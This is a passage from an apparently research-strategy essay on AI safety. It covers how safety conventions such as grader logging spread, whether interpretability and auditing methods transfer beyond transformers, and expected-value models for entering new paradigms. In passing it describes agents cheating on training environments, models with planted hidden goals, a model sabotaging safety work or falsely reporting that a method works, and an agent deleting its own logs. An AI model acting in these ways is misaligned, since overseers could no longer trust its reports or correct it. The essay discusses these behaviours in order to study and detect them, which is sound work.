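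In AI, a funder could pay for new training environments on condition that their graders record commands, and a laboratory could refuse to buy environments whose graders don't. The researcher needs only one sympathetic person with a budget, who may be easier to find than agreement across an industry. But funding doesn't guarantee cooperation. The National Science Foundation's support gave Rabinow a position at Synberc but gave the biologists no reason to work with him. A condition works best when the funder can check it directly, for example by running the environment and looking for the record before making the final payment.

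### Working through standards and law

The IETF also has a much older rule that every RFC must discuss security. Brian Carpenter, an Internet engineer formerly at CERN, recalls in a mailing-list thread that security sections became normal around 1989 but were mostly very weak for years. Many authors wrote only "Security issues are not discussed in this memo", which is also the thread's title. Carpenter traces the sentence to 1992, but Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Thou Shalt Discuss Security*, found it in a 1990 RFC, where it was the entire first security section in the series.

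In October 1993, new instructions to authors made the section compulsory, but they did so in a single sentence with no advice on what to write. The engineers at the 1997 workshop concluded that authors would keep leaving the section empty until someone showed them what an acceptable analysis looked like. They also doubted that there were enough people to do the work. Protocol designers often lacked the time, interest or training, and the IETF could not order its volunteer security experts to help.

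Rescorla and Korver (2003) called the earlier sections "relatively weak" and gave detailed advice in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, published that July. Authors must now say which attacks are out of scope and why, and which attacks the protocol does and doesn't resist. They must consider a list of specific attacks, such as eavesdropping and altering messages in transit. The guidelines also warn that the steering group will generally reject a proposed standard without strong authentication, a reliable way to check who is communicating.

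Whitaker and colleagues studied 8,437 RFCs published over 49 years. They judged how much a section covered by searching it for keywords from ten topics in the 2003 guidelines.

| | Before the 1993 rule | Between the rule and the guidelines | After the 2003 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFCs with a security section | 27% | 94% | 99% |
| Average length of the section | 39 words | 170 words | 324 words |
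| Average number of topics mentioned, out of ten | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The rule cannot explain all of the increase in the first row, because the share of documents with a section had already risen above 90 per cent in the year before it took effect. Either authors knew the rule was coming or it formalised what they already did. Length and coverage improved only after the rule took effect, which is better evidence that it helped. But there was no comparison group, and attacks on the Internet were increasing at the time, so authors had other reasons to write more.

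Whitaker and colleagues also found more discussion of security outside the required section. That finding is weaker because it relies on a program to identify paragraphs about security. The program was right 82 per cent of the time, but only 22 per cent of the test paragraphs were about security, so labelling every paragraph "not about security" would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

A standard needs a body that can reject work that doesn't follow it. The standard can then reach people who would never have adopted it voluntarily, and it can last after its creators lose interest. A law can also bind companies that took no part in writing it, but legislators are slow and may write into law a technical detail that researchers soon want to change. Even a good standard may go unused. Farrell and Tschofenig acknowledge that the IETF does not control who implements its designs, and Whitaker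 and colleagues point out that secure versions of two basic Internet protocols had existed for years with little use.

### Compliance in form only

A security section can satisfy the rule and still be wrong. In 2018 the IETF published RFC 8342, a design for storing the settings of network devices. Its security section was 115 words long, about the median for the series, so counting sections or words would not have revealed a problem. The section stated that the design had no security impact. Other researchers then showed that the design left it unclear who should clear out old entries, which allowed an attacker to disable a network.

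Authors can also name a solution without checking that it works. In *Guidelines for Specifying the Use of IPsec Version 2*, Bellovin (2009) complained that many draft standards in effect told readers to "just use IPsec", a set of protocols for protecting Internet traffic. One earlier standard had specified IPsec for the messages that computers use to find their neighbours on a local network. IPsec's automatic method for agreeing on encryption keys needed a working connection, which the computers couldn't have until they had found their neighbours. Rescorla and Korver had told authors in 2003 that it wasn't enough to rely on another security protocol without explaining what it would protect. Authors were still doing this in drafts six years later, though reviewers could correct a draft before publication.

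In *Methodology for Researching Security Considerations Sections*, an unfinished proposal, McFadden and Mills (2020) describe a test of whether authors respond to major security incidents. One of them counted the words in security sections published from 2003 onwards and found no significant change after such incidents. Word counts are a crude measure, since an author can improve an analysis without changing its vocabulary, but the result fits the suspicion that some sections are written as a matter of routine.

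People could also follow an AI convention in form but not in substance. Suppose an environment hub requires a list of known exploits with every package. Authors could comply by writing "none known", and the hub would record high compliance. An auditor could check the lists by picking 20 environments in which she has already found an exploit. If 19 of them come with a list but only 4 of the lists mention the exploit, compliance is 95 per cent in form and 20 per cent in substance. She would have to keep her choice of environments private, or authors might improve only those lists.

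Empty compliance can have some value. When a security section was left blank, reviewers at least knew where to look, and authors filled it in better over the following decades. Empty compliance does more harm when people treat it as evidence of safety, for example if a buyer stops testing graders because every supplier has signed a form.

### What the successful cases share

People had a reason to adopt the conventions that spread. Inspect saved testers some programming, preference learning improved companies' products, and an engineer who wrote a security section could get her RFC published. Rabinow, by contrast, had little to offer people for adopting his ideas, or to withhold if they didn't.

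Adoption also started with a small request. The 1993 rule was one sentence, and authors got worked examples ten years later, including an expanded security section for the Internet's main email protocol, whose original specification had none. Fisher's visitors likewise began with a decision one scientist was already facing. A small request is easier to accept, and the people who make it can learn from the results before they ask for more.

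Formal rules tended to work when people already followed the practice. Most RFC authors already included a security section when it became compulsory, whereas the official standards for secure email failed to attract users. A researcher who wants graders to record commands should therefore build the recorder first and persuade a few environment authors to use it. She can then ask the library's maintainers to turn it on by default, and show funders or a standards body that it works.

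These are only a few cases, and conventions that caught on are easier to find than ones that disappeared. The cases are also much clearer evidence that conventions were adopted than that they improved safety. Whitaker and colleagues thought it would be very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to show whether better security sections led to safer products. A researcher can reduce this uncertainty by measuring the harm before she promotes the remedy. For instance, she could count how often agents cheat in a set of environments, then repeat the count a year after the authors adopt her recorder.

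A default may become hard to change before she finishes working through the routes in this order. The IETF took almost ten years to go from a one-sentence rule to detailed guidance, and AI developers will start many large training runs in a period that long. If the next run is three months away, she should take a working recorder straight to the people who will run it.

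## How much work on current systems carries over

A researcher who stays with current systems can ignore most of these deadlines, but she takes a different risk, because the first AI system able to cause a catastrophe may not be a language model. If it isn't, her work will be useful only to the extent that it carries over to the new system. People who defend work on language models expect much of it to carry over. They assume that the new system will be at least as capable as today's models without being vastly superhuman, and that developers will be able to train it to do particular things.

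### Direct and indirect carry-over

Researchers could run many behavioural tests directly on the new system and keep the software that runs the tests and searches the records for suspicious behaviour.

Experimental designs may stay useful longer than results. In an auditing experiment, one team trains a model to pursue a hidden goal and other teams try to discover it. The design would work on any system that someone can train to have a hidden goal. A researcher could likewise repeat the experiment with 80 faulty environments on a new kind of agent and see whether cheating spreads to other tasks. The answer might be different, but she would already know what to ask, and AI coding assistants could do much of the rebuilding.

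The hopes for interpretability, the study of a network's internal calculations, are more speculative. One common method, sparse decomposition, breaks those calculations into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at any moment. Any general system probably needs only a small part of its knowledge for a given task, so the method might work on other architectures too. Networks that learn about the same world may also form similar internal concepts. If so, researchers could translate an unfamiliar network's concepts into those of a language model they already understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this similarity as a hypothesis.

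Work on current systems could also be useful indirectly, because language models will probably help build whatever replaces them. A model with goals of its own could sabotage safety work on its successor or steer the successor towards those goals. A model without such goals could still do damage by reporting that a safety method works without checking properly. A trustworthy model could do much of the safety research on the new system and monitor its actions. It could notice, for example, that an agent had started deleting its own logs, even if it didn't resemble that agent.

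This case has limits, several of which its defenders concede. Some methods, most clearly reading chains of thought, depend on a particular architecture. A different kind of system may also generalise from its training differently than language models do. A questionnaire that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about the new system, and a fault that researchers deliberately trained into the new system might not resemble one that arose by itself. Better-behaved language models may also be better at building their successors, which would leave less time for safety work.

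The argument also leaves out opportunity cost. Even if 80 per cent of a project's value survived a change of paradigm, the researcher might have achieved more by doing something else.

### The case for looking beyond current methods

Some researchers think the field's current paradigm is too far from the right one for much of the work on today's systems to last. A forum essay, *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, describes a conversation in which the alignment researcher John Wentworth guessed that the field was "maybe 3" paradigms away from the right one. He meant ways of understanding alignment, not ways of building AI, but a theory designed around language models could become obsolete along with them.

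Someone who shares this view would look for principles that are simple and general enough to survive a change of paradigm. A good example is the mathematician Emmy Noether's 1918 proof that every symmetry in the laws of classical physics implies that some quantity stays constant. Because the laws don't change over time, for instance, the total amount of energy doesn't change either. Her proof did not cover quantum mechanics, which came later, but the principle still held there and helped physicists narrow the search for the new theory.

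This is an argument against both rushing into the next paradigm and refining methods for the present one. Nobody yet knows enough to pick the next paradigm, and general principles would make that choice easier.

Interpretability has already been through one such change, from image networks to transformers. Barez and colleagues trace the study of circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a recognisable task in a network, to 2020 work on image networks. Researchers designed most of the field's current tools later, for the particular parts of a transformer, but the idea of a circuit carried over. By 2022 they had described an important circuit in transformers. The skills they had gained on image networks probably helped, although nobody can measure how much.

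A stronger objection is that alignment may have a central problem that no current method can solve. If so, progress on smaller problems will tend to be specific to current methods and of little use in solving the central one. Suppose engineers in the 1960s had tried to prepare for modern cyberattacks by studying how transistors fail. They would have found real faults, but chip designers later fixed most of these or built in error correction, and today's attackers mostly target software.

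Defenders of current work answer that most useful research in any field deals with small problems, and that people often can't tell whether the central problem is still unsolved. They also think the transistor comparison is misleading, because even if a future system combines many parts, the ones most likely to develop dangerous goals are the trained networks that nobody fully understands, and safety researchers already study those.

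Their most important reply is that AI systems may take over alignment research before any new paradigm arrives. Current methods would then only need to work until that happens, and the AI systems could work out how to align whatever came next.

The sceptics respond that people can't safely hand the research over to AI systems unless they can tell good work from work that only looks good. They would need to judge, among other things, whether a proposed method will still work in a paradigm that doesn't exist yet, which means solving the hard part before the handover. The other side replies that an employer can trust an expert without being able to check everything she does. Similarly, people could test an AI system's judgement and honesty on questions with known answers and then rely on it elsewhere.

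The sceptics have the stronger argument in this last exchange, because a system that is honest when people can check its work may not be honest when they can't. But researchers can study that difference in today's models. If the handover comes first, the indirect route will matter far more than whether a particular tool still works, and both sides have a reason to want research on whether models report their own results honestly.

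### Tests on recurrent models

Several teams have tested how well interpretability methods work on other architectures. An early example, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), tested three methods on Mamba and RWKV, which are recurrent models. Recurrent models summarise the text so far in a fixed-size memory and update it with each token. A transformer instead uses all the earlier tokens directly, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long.

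The first method, steering, adds a list of numbers to a model's internal calculations to try to change its behaviour. To find the list, researchers take the model's average internal state when its answers show a behaviour, such as wanting to avoid being shut down, and subtract the average when its answers show the opposite. Paulo and colleagues compared a Mamba model with a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer, and it had almost no effect on flattery in either.

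They also tried the tuned lens, which converts each layer's intermediate output into a guess at the next word. As in transformers, the guesses improved steadily from layer to layer.

In the experiment most directly relevant to safety, Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes, which are simple formulas for reading a fact from a model's internal state, on easy questions with Alice. They tested whether the probes could still find the right answer to hard questions with Bob, even though the model gave a false one.

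A score of 1 means the probe always ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Averaged over 11 tasks, one simple probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. All six kinds of probe did slightly better on Mamba, by 0.01 to 0.07. The paper's summary table shows a much larger gap for one of them because it lists the transformer's score as 0.52, but the detailed results average 0.71. A related detector, meant to flag when the model has switched to false answers, did slightly worse on Mamba. Using the same simple probe, it scored 0.82 on Mamba and 0.85 on the transformer.

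These methods needed few changes because they read the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and both architectures have those. Paulo and colleagues did not test methods for finding circuits, which depend more on how a network is built.

Later work on recurrent models had to change existing methods more. Mamba has no attention mechanism, so tools that analyse attention can't be used on it without changes. *LaTIM* (2025) rewrites Mamba's calculations to show how much each token affects the others, which lets researchers adapt those tools. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that steering improved Mamba's performance on fairly standard tasks, but leaves open whether the approach would help with large-scale reasoning.

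Sparse decomposition needed a new design before it could analyse a recurrent model's memory. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which takes the list of numbers x that represents a token at one layer and rebuilds it from learned components. If h lists how active each component is, and x̂ is the rebuilt version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises mistakes in the rebuilt list. The second penalises activity in h, so most of its entries end up at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

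In several recurrent models, each token changes a whole table of numbers. The model computes the change by multiplying every number in one list by every number in another, so two lists of 128 numbers produce a table of 16,384. An ordinary autoencoder learns components made of 16,384 unrelated numbers, which may blend several changes together. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) gives each component the same form as the model's own changes, so a component needs only 256 numbers and can replace a single change exactly where it occurs.

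To test the components, Young removed one of the model's changes, put a learned component in its place and measured how much the model's predictions shifted. In 92.4 per cent of 4,851 cases on a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights, the replacement shifted the predictions less than deleting the change did. The figure was 88.1 per cent on a small Mamba-2 model, but on a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights, the same training recipe did no better than chance.

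Outperforming deletion is also a low standard, since it shows only that the component is better than nothing. When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, fewer than 1 per cent of the components matched. A safety team that built an alarm around one component therefore could not expect to find that component again after retraining.

### Tests on diffusion and looped models

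A diffusion language model begins with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, often many at a time. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two of these models, Dream and LLaDA, and on two ordinary language models of similar size. Half-finished text contains both words and blanks, so they had to make a new decision about which positions the autoencoder would learn from. They also had to apply steering again at each of the 30 steps, as the model kept revising its predictions.

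After these changes, the method often worked at least as well as it did on ordinary models. Wang and colleagues scored steering by how strongly the intended idea appeared in the text, adjusted for fluency. In the deepest layer they tested, Dream scored up to 0.38, while the comparable ordinary model, Qwen-2.5, scored −0.02. In one of the middle layers, Qwen scored higher, at 0.14 against 0.11. Repeating the push at every step may explain part of Dream's advantage. Steering a model towards a topic is also much easier than detecting that it is hiding something.

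Looped models, which can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, are a harder test for safety. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) used the logit lens, a simpler relative of the tuned lens, and other tools to look for readable reasoning steps inside Huginn while it did arithmetic. It found little sign of them, and the results depended heavily on the layer and the decoding tool. However, running more loops improved Huginn's answers only slightly, so there may not have been much hidden reasoning to find.

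Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, had more success with models that replace some of their written reasoning with internal tokens that are not words. When a correct answer depended on these tokens, the researchers could recover the expected reasoning steps up to 65 to 93 per cent of the time. Their method for finding and verifying reasoning without knowing the expected steps in advance worked for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones.

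This is encouraging, but the method did worst when something had gone wrong, which is when a safety monitor is most useful. On logic problems, the models could nearly always reach the same answers without the internal tokens, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe may have studied an easy case. Neither study shows what would happen with a model that did most of its difficult reasoning internally.

Methods can also fail when only part of the transformer changes. Many current models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small networks and picks a few for each token. In a standard interpretability experiment, a researcher alters one internal value and observes how the output changes. Barez and colleagues point out that the alteration may cause later layers to pick different experts, so the researcher can't easily tell whether the value itself or the new experts changed the output. Some models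 have more than 256 experts in a layer, which also makes the search for circuits much larger.

### What the evidence supports for each method

The table separates what researchers have measured from judgements about how much would carry over. The judgements are rough, and they are about a move to a quite different architecture, not to the next version of a transformer.

| Method | What it depends on | What researchers have measured | Judgement |
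|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluation | A way to present the situation to the new system, and behaviour that has the same meaning there | Paulo and colleagues used the same multiple-choice questions on recurrent models and transformers. AI Safety Gridworlds ran on language models after conversion to text, but some scores were misleading | High for the situations, lower for the meaning of the scores |
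| Probes and sparse decomposition | Access to internal numbers in a form the tool can read | Probes worked about equally well on Mamba. Sparse decomposition worked on diffusion models after changes, but Young's version failed on a larger recurrent model | Moderate, with the ideas lasting longer than the code |
| Preference training | Outputs that people can compare | The method moved from simulated robots to language models | High while people can still judge the outputs |
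| Chain-of-thought reading | Difficult reasoning that has to pass through readable text | Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered much of the internal reasoning behind correct answers, and less behind incorrect ones. There was little readable reasoning inside Huginn | Low |
| Auditing experiments | A way to give the system a known fault | The experiment with Alice and Bob worked on Mamba | High for the design, unknown for the results |

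This evidence looks stronger than it is for two reasons. First, researchers are more likely to publish a method they transferred successfully than one they gave up on. Second, every system tested is a neural network that learned from text, and the models in the direct comparisons have at most about 8 billion parameters. None of these studies transferred a method to a planner such as V-JEPA 2, which outputs robot movements. A probe could probably read the planner's internal representations, but a tester could not give it a multiple-choice question about being shut down.

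Behavioural tests therefore carry over almost unchanged only to systems that read and write text. For other systems, someone has to rebuild each test, and the gridworlds show that a rebuilt test can measure something different from the original.

### How to raise carry-over without leaving current systems

A researcher can learn a lot about her method by trying it on a second architecture, ideally one that lacks whatever the method seems to rely on. Mamba is a good test for a tool that analyses attention, a diffusion model for a method that treats the next token as the model's answer, and a mixture of experts for one that alters internal values.

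Suppose a researcher has a probe that detects when a coding agent represents its own actions as cheating. She could use two small public models trained on the same data, one recurrent and one a transformer, as Paulo and colleagues did. She would train both to cheat on the same tasks, fit the probe to each, and compare it with a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels, which should do no better than chance. If the probe works on the recurrent model only when it reads the model's memory instead of its layers, the idea carries over but the code does not. She should publish how long the change took so that others can estimate how much work the next move might take.

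She should also test each architecture in at least two sizes, which would help show whether a failure came from the architecture or the scale. Young's method seemed to transfer until it was tested on the larger Qwen model.

Testing a finding on a second model is more informative if the researcher writes down a prediction first. The prediction should not mention the architecture, as "layer 14 contains a truth direction" does. "A probe trained on easy questions will find the truth on hard ones" is better because it could hold for many kinds of system. If that prediction fails on the second model, the researcher has learned something about the limits of the principle.

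A researcher designing a behavioural test can describe the situation separately from the form in which a particular system meets it. For example, an agent might be able to get full marks by editing a file of scores, and believe that no one is watching. Versions of this test could use a conversation, a coding task, and a simulated robot with access to a scoreboard. Each version needs a check that the system knows the shortcut is forbidden. Researchers did not have this check when they moved the gridworlds to language models.

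Auditing experiments stay useful longer if other people can repeat them. That requires publishing the method and training examples used to plant the fault, along with the rule for deciding whether an auditor found it. A finished model with a hidden goal is less useful, because nobody can transfer the goal to a different architecture.

She could improve the indirect route by testing how honestly a model reports on research that is hard to check. For example, she could hide a serious error in a dataset, ask the model to evaluate a safety method using that data, and see whether its report mentions the error or describes the result as a success. She could repeat the test on each new model that helps with safety research, whatever kind of system it is helping to build.

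These steps take time and aren't always worth it. If a developer could use a fix next month to protect millions of people, the researcher should deliver it first, since most of its value doesn't depend on the next paradigm. Trying a second architecture makes more sense for work meant mainly to prepare for future systems, especially before she spends another year on it.

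## How to divide effort when the next paradigm is uncertain

A researcher who makes her current work easier to transfer has less to lose by staying with it, but she still has to decide how to spend the coming year. A short calculation can show which guesses matter, but it can't settle the decision, because most of its inputs are guesses. Any value in the calculations without a source is invented.

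### One year on the new paradigm or on current systems

Let p be the chance that the new paradigm will lead the field, and let d be the value of a year of ordinary safety work on whichever system leads. Let a be the value of a year of early entry if the new paradigm leads, and let t be how much work on current systems carries over to it.

If she enters early, she gets a with probability p and, to keep things simple, nothing otherwise. The expected value is p × a.

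If a researcher works on current systems and they keep the lead, her work has value d. If the new paradigm takes over, which has probability p, her work keeps only a fraction t of that value. Its expected value is therefore d × (1 − p + p × t).

Early entry is therefore the better choice when

p × a > d × (1 − p + p × t)

If the paradigm has a 20 per cent chance of leading (p = 0.2) and the carry-over is one half, the bracket is 1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. Then 0.2a has to exceed 0.9d, so a year of early entry would have to be worth more than four and a half ordinary years (a > 4.5d). If p were 0.5, the bracket would be 0.75 and a would only have to exceed 1.5d.

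She would still learn something from entering early if the paradigm failed, so counting early entry as worthless in that case understates its value. If those lessons were worth a quarter of an ordinary year, they would add 0.8 × 0.25d = 0.2d to the expected value of early entry, and the threshold would fall from 4.5d to 3.5d.

The chance p and the carry-over t also tend to rise and fall together. A small change to the transformer is more likely to catch on than a completely different kind of system, and more of today's work would survive it. Rough guesses for the areas discussed earlier give very different thresholds:

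| Point of entry | p | t | A year of early entry must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-training environments | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 ordinary years |
| Looped transformers | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 ordinary years |
| Planning with world models | 0.05 | 0.3 | 19.3 ordinary years |

Developers already train their leading models in environments, so an alignment researcher gives up almost nothing by working on environments. To justify working on planning with world models, she would need a strong reason to think that one early year could accomplish as much as twenty later ones.

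### The option of waiting

She could also stay with current systems for a year and switch only if the new paradigm arrives. This assumes that she will know by the end of the year whether it has. The share of a that she loses by entering late is h. The example below uses p = 0.2, t = 0.5, d = 1 and a = 6, and totals the results over two years.

If she enters now, the first year is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. In the second year she does ordinary work on whichever system leads, which is worth 1, for a total of 2.2.

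If she waits, she spends the first year on current systems, which is worth 0.9. In the second year, there is an 80 per cent chance that nothing has changed and she does ordinary work, which adds 0.8, and a 20 per cent chance that the paradigm has arrived and she enters late, which adds 0.2 × 6 × (1 − h). The total is 1.7 + 1.2 × (1 − h).

If she loses half the value by entering late, waiting gives 2.3 and is slightly better than entering at once. If she loses 80 per cent, waiting gives 1.94 and entering at once is better. The two options are equal when h, the fraction lost, is about 0.58.

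In the one-year comparison, early entry was clearly better, because 6 is well above the threshold of 4.5. Waiting can still be better overall, because she finds out whether the paradigm has succeeded before she commits a year to it. Her total from waiting also never falls below 1.9, because if h is above about 0.83, a late entry is worth less than an ordinary year and she would do ordinary work on the new system instead.

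Changing one input at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Change from the example | Entering now is better if late entry loses more than |
|---|---|
| None | 58% of the value |
| p = 0.1 instead of 0.2 | Never better |
| p = 0.3 | 31% |
| p = 0.5 | 8% |
| a = 4 instead of 6 | Never better |
| a = 10 | 35% |
| t = 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 53% |
| t = 0.8 | 63% |

The decision about timing depends mostly on p and a. Carry-over hardly affects it, because carry-over changes only the value of the first year of current work, and only in the one case in five where the paradigm succeeds.

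### The hardest number to estimate

The value of early entry, a, is the hardest of these to estimate. It is roughly the chance that developers adopt her convention multiplied by the good it would do if they did. If adoption would be worth 60 ordinary years, a is 6 at a 10 per cent chance of adoption, 1.2 at 2 per cent and 12 at 20 per cent. She can't learn the right chance from history, since one success among three efforts from the deep reinforcement learning period is compatible with almost any rate. The value could be negative if she establishes the wrong convention or mainly helps the new method to work.

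She can estimate h more directly by asking who could change a particular default and how much harder the change would be after the next training run.

A short trial is often the best response to a very uncertain a. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a is 16 and that otherwise it is zero. The average is 4, so with p = 0.2 early entry is worth 0.8, and she should stay with current systems for 0.9. But if five weeks of work, about a tenth of the year, would tell her which case she is in, she could enter only when it pays. Her expected value would be

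0.9 × (0.25 × 3.2 + 0.75 × 0.9) = 1.33

That is almost 50% more than staying put. If she learned nothing from the trial, she would lose only 0.09. A good trial is therefore one that could change her mind, such as asking a library's maintainers whether they would accept a working patch.

### Evidence on whether a new paradigm will lead

Expert opinion gives some help in estimating p. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the research organisation FAR AI interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model with some changes, and four expected something quite different. These figures leave out the other six experts, and the sample was not meant to be representative. It included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older safety organisation whose researchers often hold different views.

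One of the four, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people had once expected the first general system to resemble AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that was then the field's most exciting result. He suspected people were making the same mistake about language models. His warning is fair, given what happened to the safety environments that researchers built for deep reinforcement learning. Another interviewee, Ryan Greenblatt, thought models might need a deeper recurrent architecture to reason without words. If press reports about GPT-6 Astra are right, such a change arrived more than two years later, but it modified the transformer rather than replacing it.

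Two of the seven thought researchers should concentrate on language models, however likely those models are to lead, because nobody can study a system that doesn't exist yet. In the model, this means that a is small. The argument is persuasive for paradigms that are only ideas, but much less so for looped transformers or V-JEPA 2, whose weights anyone can download.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates when the next paradigm will arrive using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects another advance of that size in about nine years, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gives a 25 per cent chance within five years.

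The three-year figure assumes that today is a random moment in the transformer's period of dominance. There is then a 25 per cent chance that today falls in the last quarter of the period, in which case the nine years so far make up at least three quarters of the total and at most three years remain. The same reasoning gives an 18 per cent chance that the period ends within two years, close to the 0.2 in the example.

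Alexander answers two objections. The first is that later paradigms might be harder to find than earlier ones. He replies that the number of researchers has grown very quickly and that AI systems will add to it. The second is that a new paradigm might take years to become useful, as the transformer did between 2017 and ChatGPT. He replies that developers spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have.

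A larger problem is that the result depends on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander's list of landmarks includes chain of thought, which he dates to 2024. Counting from that date gives a 50 per cent chance of another advance of that size within two years. The rule also can't identify which candidate will become the next paradigm. If a researcher assigns her candidate a third of the 18 per cent, p is 0.06, and a year of early entry has to be worth about 16 ordinary years.

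Most candidate paradigms fail or take much longer than their supporters hope. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes spiking neural networks, whose units send signals only when their inputs change, as real neurons do. Researchers have proposed them as an alternative to standard networks since the 1990s. They use less energy, but ordinary hardware runs them poorly and few people have adopted them. A safety researcher who entered that field early would still be waiting for it to be widely adopted.

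Alexander also argues that developers won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data that autumn, saw no important limit on algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident, having changed its mind several times during the review. But if it is right, Anthropic has little reason to abandon language models soon. For a candidate that no leading developer has adopted, a p of 5 to 10 per cent over two years is easier to defend than 20 per cent.

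Alexander expects that if progress with language models stopped, laboratories would spend a few confused months trying out existing proposals. The conventions of the winning proposal might be open to change only during those months. A researcher who had already written a test or logging tool for that proposal could offer it immediately, while one who had waited for proof that the proposal worked would probably be too late.

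### When early work is worth more

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord considered when an hour of work on preventing a catastrophe does the most good. He pointed out that one reason to wait is that the further away a danger is, the less people know about its form, so they may spend years on the wrong problem or on one that others would have solved anyway.

Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. A field heading in the wrong direction loses more the longer it continues, so it is better to change its course soon. People can use skills for more years if they learn them sooner, and new researchers can recruit others. Some projects also have steps that must happen in order. Ord was less sure how far ahead this requires anyone to begin.

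He thought that specific research done decades early could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work that helped the field grow or improved its direction could have ten times the value. He relied on a survey in which the typical expert expected roughly human-level AI in about 2040. A researcher planning the next two years faces a milder version of the problem. She knows fairly well what the candidate paradigms look like, but not which one will become dominant.

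Early entry combines setting a course with doing specific research. Persuading a library's maintainers to record agents' commands sets a course, and its value falls quickly with time, so h is high. Perfecting a probe for one small looped model is specific research, which a researcher could probably do better once she has seen the model that matters. Ord allowed that some specific research has to be done early, because people may need it to find out whether a danger is real.

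Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, all else being equal, earlier work on a risk is better because nobody knows when the risk will arrive, extra work on it has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on it later.

A simple case shows how these reasons combine. Ten people work on a problem this year and 100 will work on it next year. The value of one more person-year of work is 1 divided by the total person-years done before the danger arrives. The danger has a 10 per cent chance of arriving at the end of this year, when the total is 10. Otherwise it arrives a year later, when the total is 110.

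- An extra year of work now is worth 0.1 × 1/10 + 0.9 × 1/110 = 0.018.
- An extra year of work next year is worth 0.9 × 1/110 = 0.008.

Working now is more than twice as valuable as working later, even though the danger will probably not arrive until later. The calculation already allows for early workers solving the easy problems and leaving harder ones for everyone else, since both workers add the same amount in the later scenario. The whole advantage comes from the unlikely case where the danger arrives soon and very few people have prepared for it. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* argues that the field may be neglecting this case, because nobody would have time to deal with it later.

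There are reasons to work on both new paradigms and current systems. A new paradigm has few safety researchers, so each additional one contributes more. But if AI becomes dangerous within a year or two, the dangerous system will almost certainly be a descendant of today's language models, and only work on current systems would be ready in time.

### What changes when AI does much of the research

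These arguments assume a steady pace of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence that the pace is no longer steady. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

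Readers have to take much of this on trust, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The published index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Besides training models, companies use computing power to run the ones that help with research. Spending more on this can speed up research, so some of the effect attributed to AI also results from higher spending.

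Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much individual researchers would have to speed up for the overall pace of AI progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing doesn't grow any faster, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

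Faster research could shorten the period when a default can still be changed. If that period is normally 12 months and a newcomer needs three months to learn the method, she has nine months to influence the default. If the default settles in six months instead, she has only three, so halving the period cuts her time by two thirds. AI assistance might help her learn faster, but outsiders use released models while a laboratory's staff use newer ones.

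Outsiders may also misjudge how much time they have. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

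AI can write code and training environments quickly, but people still set the pace of building chip factories and negotiating contracts and agreements between companies, so not every default would become hard to change twice as fast.

### Whether automation makes it cheaper to catch up

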